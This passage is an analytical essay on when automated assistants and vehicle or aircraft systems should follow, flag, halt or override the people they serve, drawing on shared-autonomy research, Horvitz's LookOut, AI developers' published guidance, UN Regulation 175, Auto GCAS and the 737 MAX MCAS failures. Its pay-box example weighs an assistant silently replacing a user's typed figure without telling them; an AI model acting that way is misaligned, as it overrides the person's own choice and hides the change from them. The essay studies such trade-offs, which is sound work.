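Some designers switch control instead of blending it. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose a rule named Flip-Team for deciding when control should pass between a person and a machine. It takes account of how likely the person is to step in. Suppose the machine is in control and leaving it there would cost Δ more than having the person in charge. Taking over costs the person h in attention, and an agreed handover costs a further a on the machine's side. If the machine does not offer a handover,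 the person's attempt to take over succeeds only with probability p. The rule compares the expected costs of three choices. The table uses Banik and Hovakimyan's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, with an invented Δ of 0.6:

| Choice | Expected cost | Alert person (p = 0.7) | Inattentive person (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | Δ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rely on the person to take over | h + (1 − p)Δ | 0.48 | 0.72 |
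| Agree on a handover | h + a | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The machine can carry on and rely on an alert person to intervene, but it should offer a handover to an inattentive one. Relying on the person can carry the lowest penalty only if p, the chance that they take over, is at least h / (h + a), which is 0.6 here. This resembles the 60% threshold in the pay-box example because both divide one penalty by the sum of two, but the pay-box threshold applies to the chance that the person has made an error. Flip-Team also protects the person's authority by letting the machine take back control from them only if they agree.

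Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a set height. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. These totals are reductions of 6% and 11%, not the 35% and 47% given in the paper's conclusion. A simpler rule, which called in the person whenever the drone was too far from its target, had the highest cost, at 55.3. No real people took part. The rule also assumes that the person and machine already share a goal, so something else must infer that goal before the rule can help decide who should act.

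### When the assistant has the wrong goal

Critics of goal inference worry most about an assistant that is confident and wrong, because the person then has to overcome the assistant as well as do the task. Dragan and Srinivasa measured this by asking eight students to grasp objects with a robot that copied their arm movements. They arranged for the robot to predict the right object in half the tasks and the wrong one in the other half. Tasks averaged about 28 seconds, and those with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one. Aggressive help beat timid help on hard tasks when the prediction was right, but did much worse when it was wrong.

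Dragan and Srinivasa estimated from these results that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong takeover lost about five times as much time as a right one saved, so the robot would need to be at least 84% sure. The 75% in the pay-box example would not be enough at that ratio. The estimate comes from few people and an unusual interface, and the right threshold for any other assistant will depend on how much its wrong takeovers lose and its right ones save.

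Dragan and Srinivasa also found that this kind of failure tends to correct itself. When the robot set off towards the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. The researchers also proved that with blending, a person can always get a stuck arm moving again, except in a contrived case where the robot always exactly cancels their command. But aggressive help made people's movements less precise, and so harder to interpret. In newer systems, according to *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), models that work from images and language often switch back and forth between guesses about the person's goal. The person could then end up resisting first one wrong goal and then another.

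An assistant can seem to be working against a person even when it has the right goal. Ten people used Javdani and colleagues' system and a standard confidence-based blend to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The new system needed less input and was faster, and people noticed the speed. Yet they felt more in control with the blend and leaned towards preferring it, with an average of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant the blend, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the new system. The difference was not statistically significant. One person who had become faster with the new system still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own". People who preferred the new system tended to let the robot do most of the work and nudge it towards the right object, while those who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot.

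The user's experience may matter too. Zhou and colleagues' system helped an expert user with quadriplegia finish tasks on a real robot arm 15.5% faster with no loss of success, but he ranked unaided control first. In their 2013 follow-up, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that how much control the robot takes should depend on its confidence in both itself and the user, and on who the user is.

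Some of the discomfort comes from not knowing what the robot is trying to do. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose most direct route to a tissue also leads towards a cup. The person can't tell which one the robot is heading for, so they have to stay on guard even when it has guessed correctly. The paper proposes that the robot take a somewhat less efficient path that makes its guess obvious, so that the person can object early.

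Most of these safeguards depend on the person noticing the assistant's action and resisting it. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick sees it go the wrong way and pushes back. But an applicant whose assistant replaces their pay figure without telling them sees nothing unusual, and the assistant treats their silence as agreement. If the applicant really has no deductions, the change is a mistake that neither of them will notice before the lender does.

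## The case for stopping to tell the person

In the pay-box example, the assistant has the employment contract and the applicant knows whether they have deductions, so neither can settle the matter alone. A third view is that the assistant should report what looks wrong and leave the decision to the person, who can then consider both facts before anyone changes the form.

Supporters agree with defenders of following that the person should have the last word, and with defenders of goal inference that a slip isn't a decision. They object to both following and silent correction because the person never finds out that anything looked wrong. An applicant who sees a note beside the net pay box can fix a slip in seconds, and one with no deductions can dismiss the note. The answer also helps with the rest of the form, because an assistant that has learned there are no deductions doesn't need to query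 the annual figure.

A flag can also catch mistakes if the assistant gives a reason for it. An applicant who thinks "net" means "before tax" may notice the error if the assistant explains that the figure matches the gross salary in their contract and that net pay is pay after deductions.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is the classic account of when software should ask the user. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that worked inside the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

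Horvitz starts with the choice between acting and doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(do nothing) = p · u(do nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(do nothing, unwanted)

Here u is the value of each outcome to the user. The two options are equally good at the threshold

p* = C / (C + B)

where C is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, and B is the gain from acting when they do. The 60% threshold for correcting the pay figure is the same formula with C at 150 and B at 100.

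Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Asking is usually a little worse than acting straight away if the user wants the service, but usually better than acting if they don't. It is therefore often the best choice when the probability that the user wants the service is middling. The software should do nothing below a lower probability threshold, act above an upper one, and ask in between.

The thresholds shift with the user's situation. The software should be surer before it acts when someone is concentrating hard on another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then. It should act on less certainty when someone is in a hurry and would lose more by not getting help. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves.

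LookOut had to estimate whether someone wanted a service, and a shadowing assistant has to estimate whether someone has made an error. The same arithmetic applies to both, but the consequences of a wrong guess differ. If LookOut opened an unwanted calendar, the user could close it and their email was unchanged. A false correction replaces something the person got right, which is a reason to set the upper threshold higher.

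### What a flag is worth

Suppose that reading and answering a flag costs the applicant 5 units of attention, on the same invented scale as before. With the chance of an error at about 75%, the options compare as follows:

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.748 × 100 | 74.8 |
| Correct silently | 0.252 × 150 | 37.8 |
| Flag, if everyone reads it | 5 | 5 |
| Flag, if half dismiss it unread | 5 + 0.5 × 74.8 | 42.4 |

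If every applicant reads the flag and answers correctly, flagging has by far the lowest expected cost. But an applicant who dismisses the flag unread leaves the figure unchanged, so the assistant has in effect followed them and also used some of their attention. If half of applicants do this, the expected cost of flagging rises to 42.4 and silent correction looks better. The two options have equal expected costs when about 44% of applicants dismiss the flag.

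Ignored flags also narrow the range of probabilities in which flagging is the best of the three options:

| Flags dismissed unread | Follow if the chance of an error is | Flag if it is | Correct silently if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 5% | 5% to 97% | Above 97% |
| Half | Below 10% | 10% to 72.5% | Above 72.5% |
| 90% | Below 50% | 50% to 60% | Above 60% |

Once people ignore more than about 92% of flags, flagging is never the best choice.

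Supporters of flagging can answer that 150 understates the harm of a false correction. It may account for a rejected application, but it leaves out the harm of applicants signing a form that contains a figure they have never seen. If the harm of a false correction is above about 168, flagging is the better choice even when half the applicants ignore the flag.

Open correction raises a harder objection. Suppose the assistant changes the figure in plain view and adds a note with an undo button. Applicants who ignore the note end up with the assistant's figure, and the expected loss is 5 + 0.5 × 37.8, or 23.9, well below the 42.4 for flagging. The disagreement is about which figure should stand when the applicant isn't paying attention. Supporters of flagging would keep the applicant's own figure because it is the only one the applicant has chosen. In this example, keeping it raises the expected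 loss by about 18 units per form.

### When the next step can't be undone

The applicant can't ignore a halt the way they can ignore a flag, but a halt delays the work. Suppose we count a halt as a loss of 20 units, because the applicant may be away from the screen.

An error is easy to fix while the form is still open. If the applicant will see all the figures again on a review page, and fixing one there counts as a loss of 4 units, then leaving the doubtful entry alone means an average loss of about 3, compared with 5 for a flag and 20 for a halt. The assistant would do better to save its note for the review page.

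The calculation changes when the assistant is about to submit the form, because an error can't be corrected afterwards and carries the full loss of 100. If half the applicants ignore flags, the average loss is 42.4 with a flag and 20 with a halt, so the assistant should halt, even though this takes some time. The same reasoning applies before an agent makes a payment, sends an email or permanently deletes a file.

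Steps that are easy to undo at first can become hard to undo later. Changing one figure takes a moment, but if the assistant has built fifty entries on it, someone has to find and check all fifty. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to raise a doubt about a step before building on it. In a code editor, where suggestions are easy to undo, stopping would be more disruptive than most of the errors it prevented.

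Stopping can also do irreversible harm. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about one box may miss a filing deadline at nine in the morning, so someone has to decide in advance what should happen if no one answers.

### What AI developers ask of their models

The guidance two leading developers publish for their models is closer to flagging than to following or silent correction. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to what people intend. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose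 and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the most relevant passage, which is about people who might regret what they are doing. OpenAI doesn't want a model that only follows instructions literally, but it also objects to one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

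An assistant that silently subtracts estimated deductions from an applicant's pay figure has predicted that the applicant would agree to the change, then acted as if they had agreed.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, takes a similar position. The January 2026 version lists standards of a good professional, which include speaking up when a course of action looks mistaken and then respecting the decision of the person in charge. It also says that when a user asks for help with one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Mowshowitz writes that, in general, OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. The two documents still lead to much the same behaviour when the assistant suspects an error.

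Both documents are mainly about requests, and neither has a rule for an assistant that continues someone's actions without being asked. The user with the angry email has told the model what to do, so the model can compare the request with the user's likely interests, but the applicant has only typed a number. The nearest guidance in the Spec is a new subsection on context. According to Newsroom America, it explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's intentions. That leaves open whether a typed figure should count as an instruction to use it, as evidence of what the applicant wants, or as neither.

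Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email example seems open to that criticism, because a warning takes one sentence and the sender can judge it at once. The example gives little guidance to a completion tool that has to decide whether to interrupt someone over an odd variable name.

### A rule for people who fill in forms

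Tax advisers had to deal with clients' mistakes long before AI assistants did. In the United States, Treasury Circular 230 sets the rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent clients before the Internal Revenue Service. Section 10.21 requires a practitioner who knows that a client has made an error in a tax return, or left something out, to tell the client promptly and explain the consequences. It does not require the practitioner to correct the return or report the client, so the client decides what to do next.

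This rule supports flagging in work where a wrong figure can do serious harm. It also shows how a duty to inform differs from a duty to obey. Section 10.34 of the same circular limits what a practitioner may advise a client to put on a return, so the adviser doesn't have to help with every choice the client makes, even though the client controls the form.

The duty in section 10.21 depends on knowledge, however, and an assistant that estimates a 75% chance of an error does not know there is one. Section 10.34 is the better comparison for doubtful information. It generally lets practitioners rely in good faith on what a client tells them, but requires reasonable inquiries when the information appears incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete. A gross salary in a net pay box, with the contract open beside it, seems to require such inquiries.

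A tax adviser sees a client's return a few times a year and can raise several questions in one conversation. An assistant that watches every keystroke has thousands of chances to interrupt, so a rule that suits an adviser could make the assistant unbearable.

### The problem of false alarms

When errors are rare, most flags will be wrong even if the detector is good. Suppose a person makes 100 errors in 10,000 steps. A detector that catches 90% of them produces 90 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct steps, it produces 495 false flags. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, point to a real error.

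Catching more errors barely helps. A detector that found all 100 would still be right in only 17% of its flags. Fewer false alarms make much more difference:

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 90% |

A flag that is right 15% of the time can still be worth showing. With the costs from the pay-box example, following the person through all 10,000 steps would cost 10,000 units, or 100 for each of the 100 errors. Flagging would cost 3,925 if the person reads every flag, with 2,925 for the flags and 1,000 for the 10 missed errors. Silent correction with the same detector would cost 75,250, because the assistant would spoil 495 sound steps at 150 units each and still miss the 10 errors. Poor detection is therefore one of the better arguments for flagging, because a false flag takes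 a little of the person's attention but leaves the work intact.

People learn to pay less attention to flags after false alarms. Someone who checks six flags and finds one error has good reason to skim the seventh, and designers of aircraft protection systems worry about nuisance activations for similar reasons. If the person in this example ignores more than about two-thirds of the flags, flagging does more harm than following them throughout. When errors are minor, flagging can do more harm even if the person reads every flag. If each error did only 20 units of harm, the total would be 2,000 units for following and 3,125 for flagging.

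An assistant can improve these odds by flagging only when it has specific evidence. The flag in the pay-box example is correct about 75% of the time because the assistant has found the same number labelled as gross pay in the contract. A detector that flags anything unusual usually lacks comparable evidence.

Even a correct flag fails if the person can't judge it. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that handing someone a decision doesn't work if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. If a coding agent asks a manager about a database the manager has never worked with, the manager may approve whatever the agent proposes, and the project's records would then show that a human made the decision.

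### When to interrupt

People who teach practical tasks don't point out every error immediately. For *HoloAssist*, Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2023) recorded 350 pairs of people working through 20 tasks, such as assembling furniture or setting up a printer. One person did the task wearing a headset with a camera, while the other watched the video remotely and gave spoken advice. Instructors interrupted within five seconds when a mistake was critical. They left other mistakes for later, and the person doing the task sometimes corrected those first.

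Consistent with the expected-cost argument, the instructors tended to interrupt quickly when an error would block the next step, for example when someone was inserting a controller into a games console. They held back when the error would probably sort itself out, as when someone dropped a wrench while assembling furniture.

The researchers had explained the task to the instructors in detail and given the performers only a rough description. An instructor therefore seldom had to wonder whether the performer had a good reason for doing something odd, an advantage that most assistants lack.

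Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI models could detect the mistakes, which made up around 6% of the small actions in the recordings. When the models labelled an action a mistake, they were right only 10% to 13% of the time, while random guessing scored 15%. These were simple baselines from 2023, tested on a tenth of the data, so they are a poor guide to current models. They do show that the hypothetical detector in the calculation above was not unusually bad by 2023 standards.

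Timing matters even when a person is willing to be interrupted. Horvitz measured how long LookOut's users read a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message. An ignored offer disappeared after a while, but it stayed longer when LookOut had estimated a higher chance that the user wanted help. LookOut also had a quieter setting that put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. The mark takes almost no attention but is easy to overlook.

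Code suggestions take up attention whether or not the programmer accepts them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions with the 2022 version of Copilot and label what they were doing. The programmers had spent 22.4% of the time thinking about or checking suggestions and 14.05% writing new functionality. Today's suggestions are better and may need less checking, but the programmer still has to read them.

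Mozannar and colleagues also note that programmers may accept a suggestion before checking it, for instance because accepted code appears in colour and is easier to read. A click is therefore weak evidence of what a person has read or decided. The same must be true when the click dismisses a flag. A developer who counts dismissals can't tell whether people considered the flags and disagreed or closed them unread.

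An assistant can also save the person's attention by staying quiet when it is likely to be wrong. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) used 1,136 real conversations to test whether language models could predict the next change a user would request to a document or piece of code. With five guesses, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, predicted the real request 47% of the time. It succeeded 57% of the time when the request contained nothing new, but only 18% when the user brought in information from outside the conversation. For example, one user wanted an email about a training session to say that it could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which had not come up earlier in the conversation.

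Kikuta then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether any of the five guesses would match, and to show them only if a match seemed likely enough. At one setting, the share of displayed sets that contained the real request rose from 47% to 62%, and users would have seen 72% fewer suggestions. But the filter kept only 37% of the matches. That may be acceptable for suggestions, because a user who misses one can type the request. The same filter on error flags would hide nearly two-thirds of the useful warnings, and the person couldn't tell which ones. The users in the logs never saw these suggestions, so the study couldn't measure how much annoyance the filter would prevent.

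*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often people want an agent to stop. Most agents do a whole task and let the user check it at the end. Seven of the eight people in an initial study disliked this, but constant checking was no better. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

The researchers built a scheduler that picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. For each possible gap between checks, it adds the time to confirm the work so far, the time to find the first error if there is one, and the time for the agent to redo everything from that point. In their shopping task, the agent took 8 steps of 20 seconds, and each step had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the agent would finish the task without an error about a third of the time. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the user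 checks at the end, it must spend 140 seconds redoing seven steps. If the user checks after step 4, it must spend 60 seconds redoing three.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With the scheduled checks, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

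These results support asking questions early rather than late, but the conditions favoured interruption. The agent made an error in six of each person's seven trials, so checks often found one. The participants also had no work besides supervising the agent. The scheduler counts only time, so it would treat a wrong purchase and a wrong mouse click alike if they took equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers explore compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears.

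The participants were also checking an agent's work rather than their own. An applicant who rechecks a figure they typed may see the number they meant to enter and confirm the wrong one.

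## The case for overriding only at fixed safety limits

A fourth view, which engineers developed for cars and aircraft, is that a system should leave the person alone until a defined danger is near, then override them without asking. The reason for not asking is that a flag only helps someone who has time to read it. If a driver 1.5 metres from a shop window presses the accelerator instead of the brake, and the car gains speed from a standstill at 3 metres per second every second, it will hit the glass after one second.

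Until they reach a safety limit, the person has all the control that those who favor following want them to have. They can brake late, take a bad route or fly low over a ridge, and the system does not intervene. Once the danger is near, the system needs little information about the person's intent, because almost no one means to crash.

Horvitz's threshold for acting, C / (C + B), shows how little certainty a system may need before it overrides a driver. If a needless intervention delays the driver for a moment (C = 1) and preventing a crash is worth 99 times as much (B = 99), the system should act whenever the chance of driver error is above 1%. A crude guess is good enough for that. The same guess would be dangerous on a motorway slip road, where drivers often press the accelerator hard on purpose and a car that fails to speed up may cause a crash. A fixed safety limit restricts the system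 to situations where a wrong guess does little harm.

A fixed limit is also easier to test than a judgment about someone's goals. A regulator can put a car in front of a wall, press the accelerator and measure what happens.

### Pedal errors and UN Regulation No. 175

UN Regulation No. 175 applies this approach to drivers who press the wrong pedal. It came into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations lists 59 parties that apply it, though each country decides whether to make the system compulsory. Japan proposed the rule because its older drivers are eight times more likely than other generations to do this, according to a UN announcement carried by IEU Monitoring (2024). The rule covers only cars without a clutch pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors that also involved gear confusion happened in automatics.

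The system detects objects in front of and behind the car and limits sudden acceleration towards them. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the regulation's test. Testers place the stationary car 1.0 and 1.5 metres from an obstacle and press the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going without the obstacle.

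The car's power determines which of the two speed limits matters. The car in the example above would reach the window, 1.5 metres away, at 10.8 km/h, so the 30% rule requires it to slow to about 7.6 km/h. A car that accelerates at 5 metres per second every second would arrive at 13.9 km/h. A 30% cut would leave it at 9.8 km/h, so it has to meet the 8 km/h limit instead. Either car can pass the test and still break the glass, but a 30% cut in speed removes about half the energy of the impact.

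The regulation does not depend on knowing the driver's intentions. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a separate specification for the same kind of system, states that with current technology "it is impossible to determine the driver's true intentions". It relies instead on two observable signs: an obstacle directly in the car's path, and a driver who presses the accelerator faster and deeper than usual. People brake hard in an emergency, so a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will usually press it hard too.

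Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, but according to ISO it gives the driver's actions priority, so it can't suppress acceleration while the driver is pressing the accelerator, even by mistake. Its sensors are also designed for more distant objects and have trouble detecting a nearby wall or window. Unlike designers of emergency braking, who treat pressing the accelerator as a sign that the driver wants to go, designers of pedal-error systems treat a hard press in front of a wall as a sign of a mistake.

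The driver can still move their foot to the brake, and the car must show a visual warning, which may be the first sign that they are pressing the wrong pedal. In the regulation's test, the driver can't show that they mean to accelerate by pressing harder, because the pedal is already fully down. The regulation allows the function to be off, but the car must then show this, and the regulation sets conditions for when the function must turn back on.

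Amendments adopted in June 2025 extended the rule. All 37 parties present voted in favour, as GlobalAutoRegs records, and the changes came into force on 11 January 2026. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026), the ministry's announcement, sets out three additions:

| | Original rule | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Vehicles and walls | Vehicles, walls and pedestrians |
| Car's movement at the start | Standing still | Standing still or creeping |
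| Vehicles covered | Passenger cars | Passenger cars and goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes |

An automatic car creeps when it is in gear and the driver presses neither pedal, which is how many people park. The test for a creeping car is weaker than the one for a standing car. A creeping car must avoid the obstacle or begin to suppress acceleration by the time it hits, with no limit on impact speed. Japan will require the amended standard for new models from September 2030 and for models already in production from September 2032.

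False activations are the main objection. When Japan presented its proposal to the UN working group, the French expert asked what was known about them, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. A driver trapped on a level crossing, for example, may need to accelerate through the barrier ahead, but the system can't tell that barrier from any other obstacle. A needless intervention there does far more than 1 unit of harm. Such cases are very rare compared with parking errors, so the rule can still be a good one, but the system makes things worse for drivers who did nothing wrong.

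Some carmakers have gone beyond a fixed limit. Honda's *Unintended Acceleration Mitigation* describes a system that can act even with no obstacle nearby, if a sudden press of the accelerator suggests that the driver has hit the wrong pedal. It could prevent crashes that start farther away, but it has to distinguish a mistake from deliberate hard acceleration without the evidence a nearby obstacle would provide. This is closer to goal inference than to overriding only at fixed limits.

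### Speed limits that the driver can exceed

European law treats speeding differently. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, maps or both and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The accelerator may push back against the driver's foot, but the system must not prevent the driver from going faster. The driver can also switch it off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car.

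The driver can overrule one system and not the other, even though both respond to something a car can measure. A driver doing 60 in a 50 zone usually has time to notice an alert and slow down. The driver may also have a reason for their speed, such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre, or the system may have the wrong limit because it read a sign meant for a side road. In either case, forcing the car to slow down would make it suddenly lose speed in traffic.

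Speeding contributes to many deaths, so one could argue that the European rule gives drivers too much freedom. Supporters of fixed safety limits can accept that and still object to overriding a driver who is speeding, because speeding raises the risk of a crash over a whole journey, but at most moments no crash is about to happen.

### Auto GCAS

The best evidence for this view comes from the F-16 fighter. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G (eight times the force of gravity). His jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright, pulled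 it into a 5 G climb and levelled it off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems relied mainly on warnings, which produce false alarms and don't help a pilot who is unconscious or disoriented. Even an alert pilot may misread the warning or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as a collision gets closer, so the pilot can see when the system is about to act. If the pilot does not pull away, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

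The designers ranked the system's requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the pilot or aircraft in danger, for example by making the aircraft lose control or exceed what it or the pilot can withstand.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

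The ground collision-avoidance system ranks not interfering with the pilot first and preventing collisions last. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source effort to build similar systems, gives two reasons for this order. Pilots will switch off a system that constantly interferes, and a needless climb can distract or disorient them.

Suppose one version of the system would prevent 98% of ground collisions if left on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off for a fifth of their dangerous flying. It then prevents 0.98 × 0.8, or about 78%, of the collisions. A more restrained version that always stays on prevents more, even if it catches only 90%. These figures are invented, but F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off.

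The ranking also determines what the system does when it is unsure. If it can't verify its sensor readings of which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, even if the pilot needs help, because a climb based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

To find out what pilots would consider interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment when pilots no longer consider a recovery needless and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. If a pilot would welcome help from 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system has 1.5 seconds to act.

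Time to impact depends on both an aircraft's height and how fast it is descending. Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height, but an aircraft flying level 100 metres above flat ground may be in no danger, while one descending at 200 metres per second from the same height will hit the ground in half a second.

In an article from before mid-2022, AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the latest in July 2020. AFRL developed the system, so it has an interest in the count, and a list of rescues leaves out any needless activations. The accident record is more persuasive. Ground collisions had accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s with Auto GCAS had no such accidents for at least eight years after the Air Force installed the system.

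Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots to learn why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. Pilots also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests, because the arrowheads let them anticipate it, and because it flew the same wings-level 5-G climb they had learned in training. The test pilots had long experience with the system, so squadron pilots who met it for the first time might have been more wary.

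The interviews also raised a problem with making the limit visible. The arrowheads show pilots how close the ground is, which could tempt some to fly lower and rely on the system to save them. Lyons and colleagues point out that the system's designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before.

### Staying as close as possible to the driver's input

Pedal-error systems and Auto GCAS each deal with a single kind of danger. In 2017, researchers at MIT led by Wilko Schwarting published a more general method for cars, which they called parallel autonomy. At its core is an optimisation problem:

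minimise ‖u − u_human‖² subject to P(collision | u) ≤ ε

Here u is the steering and acceleration the car carries out, u_human is what the driver commands, and ε is the highest acceptable chance of a collision. The car computes the action closest to the driver's that keeps the risk within the limit, and repeats the calculation as the traffic moves. If the driver's own action is within the limit, the car carries it out unchanged. By contrast, a system that blends the driver's command with its own using a fixed weight alters the driver's steering even when that steering is safe.

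Suppose a driver is about to pass a cyclist and their steering would leave a gap of 0.5 metres. The cyclist may wobble towards the car, and the system treats the size of the wobble as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The chance that the wobble exceeds the gap is 4.8%. If ε is 1%, the gap must be at least 2.33 × 0.3, or about 0.7 metres, so the system moves the car 0.2 metres farther out. If it estimates the wobble less precisely, it has to be more cautious:

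| Driver's gap | Standard deviation | Chance of a collision | Gap needed for 1% | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.3 m | 0.04% | 0.7 m | Nothing |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 4.8% | 0.7 m | Moves out 0.2 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 4.8% | 1.4 m | Moves out 0.4 m |

The drivers in the first and last rows do the same thing, but the system overrides only the last one, because its information is worse in that case. A limit on risk therefore depends on how well the system can measure and predict, so it is not fixed in the way that a wall is.

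The designer also has to choose ε. Even with a limit of 1%, a driver who always passed at the limit would hit about one cyclist in a hundred. With a limit of one in a million, the car in the first row would need a gap of about 1.43 metres, so the system would move a driver who had left a full metre. The mathematics keeps the change as small as the limit allows, but if the limit is very strict, the system will still override careful drivers.

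The method also needs a safe action to be available. If oncoming traffic leaves no room to move out, the car must be able to slow down behind the cyclist. Schwarting's team tested the method in simulations that included left turns across traffic and passing on busy streets, where the car often has to steer and brake together. Which safe actions are available also depends on the aircraft. A fighter has enough thrust to escape by climbing straight ahead, but the FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft has to choose between a straight climb and a climbing turn to the left or right.

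### When the sensor is wrong

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS overrode pilots because of a false sensor reading. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. The software moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

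In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used switches on the control column to bring it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and soon afterwards the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

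The pilots were less able to overrule MCAS than they would have expected. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. Pilots could cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and the Ethiopian crew did, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. When they restored the power, MCAS acted again.

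Relying on one sensor made MCAS dangerous because false activations could far outnumber genuine ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that an aircraft enters the condition MCAS was meant for on one flight in a million, and a sensor falsely reports that condition on one flight in 100,000. Then 10 out of every 11 activations are false, just as most flags are wrong when errors are rare. If two sensors have to agree and their faults are independent, false activations fall to one flight in 10 billion, or one for every 10,000 genuine ones. Faults with a common cause would make false activations more frequent than that.

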